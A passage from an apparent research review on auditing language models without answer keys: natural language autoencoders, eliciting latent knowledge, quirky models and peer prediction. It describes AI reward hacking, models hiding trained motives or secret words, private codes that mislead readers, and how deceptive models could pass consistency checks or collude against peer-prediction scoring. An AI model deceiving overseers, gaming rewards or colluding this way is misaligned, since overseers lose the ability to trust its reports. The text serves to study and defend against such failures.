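According to Wilson and colleagues, majority votes can replace an answer key when the model's errors are specific to individual problems. They recommend a varied supply of new problems and fresh labels from the current model. Freezing the labels to prevent collapse loses some of the gold update. At step 20, the original model's labels were almost as accurate as fresh ones (33% vs. 35%) but delivered only 63% of the gold update, compared with 98% for fresh labels.

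Their advice to use new problems is harder to reconcile with He and colleagues' finding that repeated training on a small set of problems resisted collapse, while training on a large set did not. Repetition may entrench wrong answers on the repeated problems without spreading them to other problems, but neither group tested this directly.

Majority voting should do worst when the same mistake affects many questions. Suppose a model has learned the common misconception that sugar makes children hyperactive. Questions about school meals, birthday parties and attention disorders could then all get wrong labels that reinforce this belief, and a larger batch would not cancel them out. Wilson and colleagues predict failure in such cases but did not train a model on shared misconceptions. The length-based flips support the prediction, although those errors were artificial. The criterion is also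 hard to apply to a new task, because measuring how coherent the errors are requires the gold update, and therefore the correct answers.

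## Can an auditor be tuned without knowing what the model represents?

The mathematics problems in the majority-vote experiments have correct answers, so researchers could check the results at the end. They can't check an auditor this way because they have no labels for what a model's activations mean.

Researchers can create some labels by planting facts in prompts. If a prompt tells a model to talk about quantum mechanics, they can train a second model to report that fact from the first model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that such training covers only facts researchers can already establish another way. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids this limit by scoring each description on reconstruction alone.

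### How the autoencoder works

An NLA consists of two modified copies of the target model, the model under study. The target model itself stays fixed.

1. The target model reads a text. The researchers record its activation *h* at one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, and scale it to length 1.
2. The first copy, the verbalizer, gets a prompt asking it to describe a vector. The activation *h* takes the place of one token's embedding, the list of numbers that normally represents a token at the model's input. The verbalizer writes a description *z* of four or five short passages.
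3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only *z* and outputs an estimate of the activation, *R*(*z*).
4. Training updates both copies to reduce the loss, the average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖² over many activations and descriptions.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with *h* as the target. The verbalizer affects the loss only through the words it samples, so it learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that lead to smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

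The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

where *h̄* is the average activation. If always guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error were 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation as input. The researchers start with supervised training, called a warm start. They give Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and ask what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. Claude sees only the text, not the activations, so its answers are guesses, and the verbalizer begins by imitating them. Training both copies on pairs of activations and Claude's answers brings the FVE to about 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to 0.6–0.8.

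The warm start also keeps the descriptions in English. In early experiments without it, some runs produced garbled text while their FVE rose. During reinforcement learning, a KL penalty discourages the verbalizer from moving far from the style it had after the warm start. The verbalizer could also score well without describing anything if it copied the input text. It does sometimes quote its input, but its descriptions are too short to reproduce the long texts used in training.

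### What auditors have found with it

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the answer was in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the prompt's only obvious cue, the word "vodka". The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions led them to suspect that some training examples had prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

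Anthropic also used NLAs to estimate how often Claude represents that it is being tested without saying so. The researchers generated descriptions of the activations at 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response if any description indicated awareness of being tested. They found such descriptions in 16% of tests for destructive actions while coding and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai.

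As expected, the NLA's measured rates of test awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven evaluations when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts to be more realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that an internal signal for artificial-looking prompts would change in the same way, even if the model had no belief about being tested. The rates are also uncalibrated. In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, the NLA detected awareness less often than Claude openly expressed it.

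Editing the descriptions tests them more directly. Claude was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", and the NLA's description mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the words about rabbits to words about mice, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to Claude's activation. Claude then switched to a mouse rhyme about half the time. The described content therefore had some effect on the output, but adding a vector about mice might promote mouse rhymes whether or not the original description was accurate.

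The best evidence comes from a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers trained to exploit supposed biases in the models that score its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide why it did so. An AI auditor with an NLA discovered this hidden motive in 12–15% of attempts, without access to the training data that implanted it. Without an NLA, the auditor succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

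In this test, the researchers took activations from a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for these biases. NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the motive behind them. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose and could not work it out from the reconstruction score.

NLAs can also recover words that models have been trained to conceal. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) used them to describe how each such model's activations differed from the original model's, and the descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models.

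### Better reconstruction, less reliable descriptions

An NLA can provide useful leads even if many of its statements are false. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia et al., 2026) measured usefulness and accuracy separately for the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. To measure usefulness, an AI judge read only the NLA's description and answered questions about the original text, such as its topic or tense, or picked the text's real continuation from ten options. To measure accuracy, another judge split the description into claims and checked each against the text.

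| Target model | Questions about the text answered correctly | Real continuation identified | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79% | 98% | 93% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85% | 97% | 83% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 86% | 98% | 76% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83% | 99% | 76% |

One text said that Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveyed that the text ended by giving someone's real name, but it replaced that name with "Kristopher Ellis" and two other invented names.

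Claims that a text doesn't support are called confabulations, but they can still be right about the activation. An English prompt with no Russian cues wouldn't support a description saying that Claude represented the user as Russian, yet that finding led to the discovery of the faulty training data. A high confabulation rate therefore doesn't mean that the same share of claims misdescribes the model. But the invented names are hard to defend in this way, and a reader without other evidence can't tell which unsupported claims are accurate.

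Lek and colleagues also trained new NLAs for three models and tracked them during training. They combined the share of confabulated claims and the number of writing defects into an index, each measured relative to its level after the warm start. The index rose with the FVE, with correlations of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.90 for Apertus and 0.96 for Gemma. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a high but roughly flat rate of false claims on Claude models, so the increase may depend on the model. Two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if neither causes the other.

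Lek and colleagues cite another study in which NLAs with different warm starts reached similar reconstruction accuracy, though some produced more plausible descriptions than others. The FVE would therefore be of little use for choosing between these NLAs.

A user also can't rely on the reconstruction reward to decide when to stop training. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* trained 12 NLAs on Qwen3-8B for 500 steps and ran a range of tests with known answers. Every test score improved during the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions got better at revealing secret words but worse at indicating the historical period of a book or the method behind a mathematical answer. The reconstruction reward improved throughout.

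The researchers then added 50 steps of training in which an AI judge rewarded true claims about the text and penalized false ones. Claims became substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. When the researchers had used the same reward throughout training, the descriptions had become vague and heavily hedged, which is one way to avoid false claims. The text provides only partial ground truth, because the judge can use it to check claims about the text but not claims about the model's reasoning.

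### How can a false detail help?

Suppose an activation represents a text about the history of Korean royalty that names no particular king. The table represents activations with four invented features and shows how the reconstructor might read three descriptions.

| | History | Korea | Royalty | A named king | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 | – |
| "A history text" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 |
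| "A history of the Korean king Jungjong" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| "A history of Korean royalty" | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |

The description with the false detail does much better than the vague true one, because the king's name also conveys "Korea" and "royalty". The accurate specific description would do better still, but the verbalizer has to sample it before training can reinforce it. If it samples only the other two, training will favor the false one.

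Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of this effect when they deleted individual claims from descriptions. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction most on average, but deleting false claims related to the text hurt it more than deleting unrelated ones. Claims about a text's general theme were also more often true than claims about specific details.

Other false details remain because they make almost no difference to the score. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gives the example of a description saying that a user is asking about trademark compliance. Changing "trademark" to "copyright" makes the description false but barely changes the reconstruction. On average, changing one claim in this way increased the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation by 0.06 degrees, while a light rewording that kept every claim the same increased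 it by 1.78 degrees.

Denamganaï tested whether the reconstructor could pick out the right description. When the alternatives were descriptions of other activations, it picked the original in all 320 comparisons. When each alternative was the same description with one claim changed, it picked the original only 60.2% of the time. The 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, so the result is compatible with guessing.

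The second figure probably makes the reconstructor look worse than it is. Denamganaï assumed that the original descriptions were true, but tested an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, the model for which Lek and colleagues found 93% of claims unsupported or contradicted. Many comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, and even a perfect judge would have no reason to prefer the original. The tiny change in angle doesn't depend on the original descriptions being true, so it is better evidence that the objective hardly penalizes individual errors.

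*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) ran a larger test on an NLA for the same model, changing 1,517 specific claims one at a time. Dingeto calls a claim grounded if changing it makes the reconstruction noticeably worse. Only about 2% of the claims were grounded, although the descriptions as a whole reconstructed the activations well. The 2% is a lower bound, because when a topic was known to be in the activation, the test detected it only 28% of the time.

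Probes trained with labels also recovered specific facts much less accurately than the general subject. The activation may therefore lack many of these facts, in which case the verbalizer could only guess them.

### Private wording

A claim can also be grounded and false. Suppose the verbalizer writes "red" whenever a story is about a baker, and the reconstructor learns to interpret "red" as "baker". Changing the word would harm the reconstruction, but the word would mislead a human reader.

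Dingeto produced such codes in small experiments with template-based stories and marketplace scenes, where the true content of every activation was known. The codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. To confirm that they were private, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one trained separately. The share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23% in the parts of the descriptions that carried codes. True claims stayed grounded, so the drop was not simply due to a worse reconstructor.

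Tests of larger NLAs have found that reconstructions depend little on the exact wording of descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions and translated them into French, which reduced FVE only slightly. When Denamganaï had another model reword descriptions, the typical rewrite moved the reconstruction only 2% as far as switching to a different activation's description would. About 5% of the rewrites moved it more than 25% as far, so exact wording may still matter for some descriptions.

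Dingeto also tried rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims. This raised the grounding score, but a separate check showed no more grounded claims than before, because the verbalizer had mainly learned to merge and rearrange sentences. Training the target model instead worked better. Dingeto's method, RECAP, adds small predictors that keep chosen facts readable from the activations. On a model with 160 million parameters, 44% of the verbalizer's statements about the chosen words were true, compared with 6% without RECAP. RECAP requires someone to decide in advance which facts matter and to supply their correct values during training, so it can't help an auditor find an unexpected problem.

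### Rewarding more than the average activation

Lek and colleagues found another weakness in the reconstruction objective. The reconstructor has to output a single vector, even when a description fits several different activations. If *μ*(*z*) is the average of the activations that fit description *z*, the lowest possible expected error is

2 − 2‖*μ*(*z*)‖

Suppose the activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, which is useful information. But left and right average to zero, as do all four directions together. The lowest expected error is therefore 2 with or without the description, so the verbalizer gains nothing by providing it.

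Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description:

*x* = *ah* + *bε*

Here *ε* is random noise, and *a* and *b* set how much activation and noise the copy contains. The reconstructor must separate the two. The verbalizer earns a higher reward if its description reduces the reconstructor's error, summed over many noise levels. For example, if the real activation points right and the noisy copy lies midway between right and up, the word "horizontal" lets the reconstructor identify right as the activation's direction.

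The table compares Flow-NLA with ordinary NLAs that the same researchers trained.

| Target model | Questions answered, ordinary | Questions answered, Flow-NLA | Claims unsupported or contradicted, ordinary | Claims unsupported or contradicted, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80% | 80% | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84% | 84% | 78% | 61% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 78% | 78% | 81% | 73% |

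Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful and contained fewer confabulations, so descriptions of activations can improve without adding more false claims. But most claims were still unsupported. Flow-NLA mainly kept confabulation from growing during reinforcement learning and did much less to remove the confabulation already present after the warm start.

The theory doesn't fully explain the improvement either, because it shows why the new reward can credit information that the old one ignores, but not why that information should make claims truer. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward may still favor unsupported wording, and that other differences between the runs make it hard to attribute the whole improvement to the reward.

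### Do repeated claims deserve more trust?

Since individual claims are unreliable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for recurring themes. They ran an NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token also appeared at the earlier positions. Recurring claims were more likely to be true.

Recurrence helps an auditor decide which claims to investigate first, but similar descriptions of neighboring activations are not independent evidence. The activations come from nearly the same text, and the same verbalizer describes them all, so it can repeat the same mistake. The researchers also tested recurrence only on claims about the text, so we don't know whether it works as well for claims about a model's beliefs or plans. If recurrence became a training reward, the verbalizer could earn it by repeating a claim everywhere, much as models trained on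 majority votes learned to answer 0 to every question.

The absence of a claim from an NLA's descriptions is also weak evidence. In the blackmail test, Claude sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the NLA's descriptions of tokens right next to that statement did not mention the suspicion.

### Do auditing models agree because they are right?

Using several different auditors should make their errors more independent. In *CUAAudit*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) tested this with five models that can read images, all much older than today's leading ones. Each model saw an instruction and a screenshot taken after an AI agent had tried to carry out the instruction, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. The benchmarks supplied the correct answers.

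The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The table gives their results for the two most accurate auditors, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last two rows are estimates that assume each auditor judged about half of the tasks successful.

| | macOSWorld | OSWorld | Windows Agent Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's accuracy | 91% | 77% | 71% |
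| Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy | 89% | 79% | 75% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Both wrong (estimate) | 4% | 15% | 19% |
| Right when they agree (estimate) | 95% | 83% | 78% |

If the two auditors' errors were independent, both would be wrong on only about 7% of Windows Agent Arena tasks. The estimated rate is 19%, which suggests that they share many errors. One likely reason is that a screenshot doesn't show everything that determines success, such as whether a file was saved correctly, so both auditors may make the same wrong assumption.

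Agreement fell on the harder benchmarks, so it carries some information about difficulty, but it fell much less than accuracy did. Someone who saw only the kappa values of 0.76 and 0.66 would have little reason to suspect that shared errors were almost five times as common on one benchmark as on the other.

### The auditor's instructions can change the result

In a tool called Petri, an auditor model invents a scenario and plays the user and the computer environment, the target model responds, and other models score the target's behavior from 1 to 10. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) varied the background material given to the auditor. Some auditors received a real codebase. Others received records of the target model taking a test of reward hacking, which here meant using unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks. The table shows the average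 reward-hacking scores from about 20 audits per condition.

| Auditor and target | No extra material | Codebase | Test records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing itself | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Grok 4.5 could look almost free of reward hacking or extremely prone to it, depending on the auditor and its material. Giving the auditor only the test summary that came with the records produced most of the increase. The researchers had expected the records to help by revealing the target's habits, but the auditor had probably learned what kind of scenario provokes reward hacking and little about the particular model. With a different description of reward hacking, the records had no clear effect, while a collection of codebases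 still lowered the scores for three of the four pairs. Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on harmful compliance or sycophancy.

The three judges agreed moderately well on the behavior scores, at 0.63–0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement couldn't show the effect of the material, because all three read the same conversation after the auditor had shaped it.

Choosing an auditor by how much misbehavior it finds would favor the test records, while choosing by realism would favor the codebase, since the judges rated Grok's scenarios as more realistic with it. Slater and colleagues suggest that the codebase may have lowered the scores by restricting the auditor's creativity, so that it missed some misbehavior, or that the target may cheat less in realistic situations. The low scores would be misleading under the first explanation and closer to the model's behavior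 in ordinary use under the second.

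## Could a deceptive model satisfy these objectives with false answers?

A false answer can arise in several ways. In an accidental error, the model doesn't know the answer, or the method reads the wrong feature, as when CCS probes followed Alice's opinion. A model can also learn to game its reward during training without any intent to deceive, as Qwen2.5-3B did when it learned to answer 0 to every question. In strategic misreporting, the model represents the right answer but gives a different one because of the effect it expects that answer to have on the reader. A score computed from the outputs can't distinguish these cases if the outputs are the same.

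### Two reporters with the same training score

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with SmartVault, an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. SmartVault chooses among sequences of actions that are often too complicated for people to follow. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each sequence, and the system picks a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. In some of these futures, the diamond is gone and someone has tampered with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering to forecast the camera's view correctly, so the paper proposes adding a reporter that answers questions about the room from the predictor's internal computation.

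People can supply training answers only for situations they understand. At least two kinds of reporter would fit those answers. A direct translator finds what the predictor represents and puts it in human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video. When people's beliefs are correct, the two give the same answers, so they have the same training loss. They differ only when the video misleads people, and nobody can label those cases. If the training answers contain human mistakes, the human simulator fits them better, because it reproduces the mistakes.

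Training might select a human simulator only because it is easier to learn, so the simulator needn't aim to deceive. But its answers are the ones a strategic liar would choose, and relying on them would favor actions that fool people.

### A false story that passes the checks

Suppose a thief has swapped the diamond for a glass copy. The predictor represents the swap, but the video shows nothing unusual. The table compares the two reporters with a liar that makes up each answer separately.

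| Question | Direct translator | Human simulator | Improvising liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond in the vault? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is the diamond missing from the vault? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does the vault still hold the diamond? | No | Yes | No |
| The first question, asked ten times | No ten times | Yes ten times | Yes six times, No four times |

The second question negates the first, the third paraphrases it, and the last row tests repeated sampling. The improvising liar fails every check, while the other two pass them all. If both are fully confident, they also have zero entropy and zero CCS loss, as expected from the proof that any yes-or-no property can satisfy CCS.

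Follow-up questions about the glass or the thief would not expose the false answers. The human simulator describes a vault that could have existed, so its answers never contradict one another. ICM's coherence score might even be higher for the false story, because an undisturbed diamond is more ordinary than a perfect copy.

### Do lies become too costly to keep consistent?

A human simulator can pass any number of logical checks on a single case with false answers, because it derives them all from the same false picture. Adding checks does work well against improvised lies, since a liar has to keep more answers consistent while an honest reporter only has to report what it represents. If each check has a 5% chance of exposing an improvised lie, the lie has an 8% chance of surviving 50 checks and a 0.6% chance of surviving 100.

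Christiano and colleagues therefore consider checks that compare many cases. Suppose some of SmartVault's plans share an innocent-looking feature. In the predictor's model, such plans have a 49% chance of leading to tampering and, independently, a 1% chance of successfully defending the diamond. People think each outcome has a 1% chance. The camera shows a safe diamond in about half of these cases.

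The human simulator attributes about half of those reassuring videos to tampering and half to a successful defense. Across all cases, it reports each explanation about 25% of the time but almost never reports both. Independent events with those frequencies would occur together about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports both in about 0.5% of cases, as independence predicts from its own frequencies. A reviewer could therefore notice the human simulator's pattern without knowing what happened in any single case.

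A dishonest reporter could in principle adjust its stories to remove such patterns. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of passing the checks always exists, since otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. They also argue that how hard it is to pass may depend mostly on how complicated the reviewers' picture of the world is. Translating honestly may become harder as the predictor grows, so lying could end up easier. They say this argument is far from conclusive and leave open the possibility that some check would make honesty easier than lying.

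Some evidence suggests that lying puts current models at a disadvantage. In Qiu, Ismail and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5, honest solutions to related mathematics problems supported one another better than deceptive ones. But mathematics is a favorable case because each result constrains many others, while a claim about one diamond has far fewer consequences to check.

### False outputs and false beliefs

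If the predictor represented the glass copy as the real diamond, even a direct translator would report that the diamond was safe. The answer would be false because the representation was false, and there would be no more accurate information to elicit. Someone reading the answer couldn't distinguish this error from a lie.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues studied models that gave false outputs while representing the truth in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. In the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he marks 23 + 45 = 78 as true.

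The researchers trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. The best of these probes, which used labels, had an AUROC of 0.79. A probe trained to match Bob's errors had an AUROC of 0.53, and one trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts had an AUROC of 0.87, so the best transferred probe recovered about 75% of the gap between these two. The truth was still readable from the activations, especially in the middle layers, though probes in later layers sometimes matched the false output.

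Mallen and colleagues trained CCS and PCA on Alice's easy questions, and each recovered 54% of the gap. Training on all the questions lowered CCS to 15% and PCA to 36%, even though the ability to train on questions nobody can answer should be an advantage of label-free methods. Encouragingly, these probes rarely switched from tracking the truth to tracking what the model was about to output. They mostly failed by being inaccurate on Alice's questions too.

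Fine-tuning trained the quirky models to output errors, but not to change what they represented internally. The experiment therefore can't show whether the truth would be as easy to read from the internal representations of a model with an incentive to mislead its overseers.

Researchers later trained models to conceal information. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without ever stating it. Questioning the model and analyzing its activations both effectively recovered the word. In later work on models that deny what they know, Cywiński and colleagues got the best results by writing the opening words of a reply and having the model continue it.

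*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within the model to report on the model's internal states, instead of training an outside decoder. *MechELK* (2026) locates and tests internal features. It identified latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's visible answer was wrong or evasive.

In the secret-word and denial experiments, the researchers chose what the model would hide, so they could grade the results. Neither these experiments nor the 2026 stress tests by Canavan and colleagues included a scheming model, one that pursues its own aims and hides them from its overseers. The failures in the stress tests were accidental, and a model trying to mislead might do worse.

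### Rewarding a report for what it predicts

Peer prediction is the main attempt to solve these problems. It scores each agent's report against the reports of others, with the aim of making honesty the most rewarding policy. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) developed it for settings such as product reviews, where nobody can verify a reviewer's experience.

In their example, a product is equally likely to be high or low quality. Reviewers have a good experience with 85% of high-quality products and 45% of low-quality ones. After a bad experience, a reviewer should think the product is probably low quality, but the next reviewer still has a 54% chance of a good experience. Rewarding reviewers for agreeing would therefore encourage the first one to falsely report "good".

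Peer prediction uses the first report to forecast the second, then rewards the first reviewer with the logarithmic score of that forecast. The forecast gives a 71% chance that the second report is "good" if the first is "good", and 54% if the first is "bad". The table assumes that the second reviewer is honest.

| Experience | Report | Chance of agreement | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
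| Bad | Bad | 46% | −0.69 |
| Bad | Good | 54% | −0.75 |
| Good | Good | 71% | −0.60 |
| Good | Bad | 29% | −0.66 |

Honest reporting has the higher expected score after either a good or a bad experience. After a bad experience, reporting "bad" is less likely than reporting "good" to match the next review, but it produces a more accurate forecast of that review.

This works only if the other reviewers are honest. If they all report "good" regardless of their experience, the best response is to do the same. Everyone then scores −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 for honesty, and the reviews reveal nothing about the product. This outcome scores so well because the forecast is still based on the assumption that reports are honest. A forecast that accounted for the pattern would predict "good" whatever the first reviewer reported, so the first report would not improve the forecast.

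### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, a paper from the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, applied peer prediction to language models. Several participant models answer a question. Another model, called the expert, predicts one participant's answer with and without seeing a second participant's. The second participant, the source, earns

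log *P*(target's answer | source's answer) − log *P*(target's answer)

An answer that gives the expert no information scores 0. In the product example, a reviewer with a bad experience would expect to score 0.03 for honesty and −0.04 for reporting "good". The expert has its own score for accurate predictions, so it has a reason to adapt to what the participants actually do.

The first theorem assumes a shared prior, meaning that all the models start with the same probabilities for everyone's answers. Under this assumption, it is an equilibrium for every model to answer honestly, meaning that no model can raise its expected score by changing its behavior alone. No other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score. Always answering "good" scores 0, because the expert learns to predict that answer.

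Models trained on different data won't have exactly the same prior. The second theorem doesn't assume a shared prior, but it requires many participants and experts from the same population, with limits on how much their beliefs vary. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium. For a question with four possible answers, if the two limits in the theorem add up to 2, it takes about 1,500 participants and as many experts to guarantee, with 95% probability, that lying gains at most 0.1. Smaller groups may also work, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

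The main training experiment used four participants and one expert. Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer the answer with the higher peer prediction score in each of 120,000 pairs. The expert that supplied the scores had only 135 million parameters, yet the training restored most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than training on direct ratings from a judge with 7 billion parameters.

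The study's largest model, with 405 billion parameters, appeared only in a test of answer quality. In that test, larger Llama models tended to score higher across the three sizes used (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters). The tests of deception used participants with at most 27 billion parameters.

Peer prediction worked better with weak experts than with strong ones. The table shows how well several scores correlated with whether individual answers were correct. These correlations are low partly because correctness takes only two values.

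| Size of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Consistency | Direct rating by a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert must rely on the source's answer, which makes honest and deceptive sources easier to tell apart. A strong expert can work out more by itself. That would explain correlations near zero, but not negative ones. With the largest expert, higher scores went to wrong answers slightly more often. They recommend using a few tasks with known answers to choose the expert, so the method still depends on some ground truth.

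The correlation between average scores and accuracy across topics also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

### What if several models lie together?

The theorems cover a model that starts lying alone, not a group that starts lying together. Qiu and colleagues varied the number of deceptive models among four copies of Llama 3.1 8B. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest models scored higher when one of the four was deceptive, but deceptive models scored higher when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest models usually scored higher even with two or three deceptive models, though the results were mixed with three. In the training experiment, truthfulness recovered with an honest majority, since only one of the four participants was told to deceive.

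In slides about the project, Qiu and colleagues suggest using large and diverse groups to make collusion harder, but describe this as closer to a heuristic than a robust solution. They suggest the same remedy for a second problem. A model has no incentive to report information that nobody else has, because that information doesn't help predict anyone else's answer. A model that knows far more than its peers could often be in that position.

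Several entrants in a contest on eliciting latent knowledge proposed rewarding a reporter when its answers help a second AI with some task. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe how the reporter and the second AI could instead settle on a private code in which false answers carry useful information. Dingeto observed such codes in small natural language autoencoders, which shows that they can arise from training without a plan to deceive.

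### Can peers stand in for the truth?

Peer prediction measures how much a report helps predict other reports, not how accurate it is. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2020) proposes rules that estimate the score a report would have received from an answer key. These rules treat a random peer's report as a noisy copy of the truth and correct for its errors.

Suppose peers are wrong 20% of the time, whether a statement is true or false. The corrected loss is

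[0.8 × (loss if the peer is right) − 0.2 × (loss if the peer is wrong)] / 0.6

A model that gives a statement a 90% chance of being true has a Brier loss of 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false. Its corrected loss is about −0.26 when the peer reports "true" and 1.08 when the peer reports "false". If the statement is true, the peer reports "true" 80% of the time, and the corrected loss averages 0.01, exactly the Brier loss. Individual scores can be far from this average, so the method needs many questions.

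Liu and colleagues estimate the 20% error rate from the reports and one bit of outside information, whether more than half of the statements are true. Without that bit, a group that reverses all its reports looks the same as an honest one, much as a CCS probe looks the same as its opposite. In tests on 14 datasets of human forecasts, the corrected scores tracked accuracy better than scores from other peer prediction methods.

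The theory also requires each agent to follow the same strategy on every question. A quirky model violates this condition because it answers Alice correctly and Bob wrongly. Finally, the agents' information must be independent once the truth of a statement is fixed. Liu and colleagues note that no mechanism can guarantee honesty without ground truth if agents share side information they could use to coordinate their reports.

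For example, suppose half of a set of statements are true, and two models judge them with 80% accuracy and independent errors. Under the rule that Qiu and colleagues use, honest reports earn about 0.07 on average. Now suppose half of the true statements and half of the false ones are popular online, and both models can tell perfectly which ones are. Honest reporting remains an equilibrium, but if both models report popularity instead, each report predicts the other perfectly and earns 0.69, about ten times as much.

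The first theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers models that alter their own answers but not models that replace them with something else they both know. Models can do this without communicating or knowing that their reports are false. Copies of one model are especially exposed to this problem because they share most of what they have learned. Qiu and colleagues also tested participants from three model families and found similar resistance to deception. That result is reassuring about prompted lies, but the experiment didn't test misconceptions that all three families learned from the same text.

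## How can a label-free method be checked before anyone relies on it?

Label-free methods are most useful where nobody has the answers, so nobody can measure their accuracy there. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using one to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. If the method didn't work, it would still produce normal-looking labels and confidence scores, so its users might discover what the paper calls a silent failure only after serious harm.

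Published accuracy figures can overstate how well a label-free method works, because researchers often use labels to make choices such as the sign of a CCS probe or when to stop a run. Stopping each run at its most accurate round would have made Qiu and colleagues' coherence method look considerably more accurate. In a fair test, researchers fix the sign, layer, prompt and stopping point by rules that a user without labels could follow, before checking the results against the labels.

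### Planting an irrelevant feature

Researchers can add a feature they know to be irrelevant, as with "Banana" and "Shed", and see whether the method's answers follow it. They don't need to know the correct answers, because they assign the feature themselves at random. With 1,000 yes-or-no questions, a method that ignores the feature should match it about 500 times, and chance alone would rarely take the count outside 470–530. A count far outside that range in either direction means the method is following the feature, since a probe's sign can be reversed.

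Passing a test with one planted feature is weak evidence that a method will pass with others. A tester who had planted only a change of tense would have passed most of the methods Canavan and colleagues tested, including those misled by a professor's opinion.

Natural features, such as a statement's political leaning, are harder to test because nobody can assign them at random. A user could measure how closely a method's answers match that leaning without truth labels. But a close match might be legitimate if one side's statements were true more often, and ruling that out would require the labels.

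### Changing the seed, the prompt and the balance

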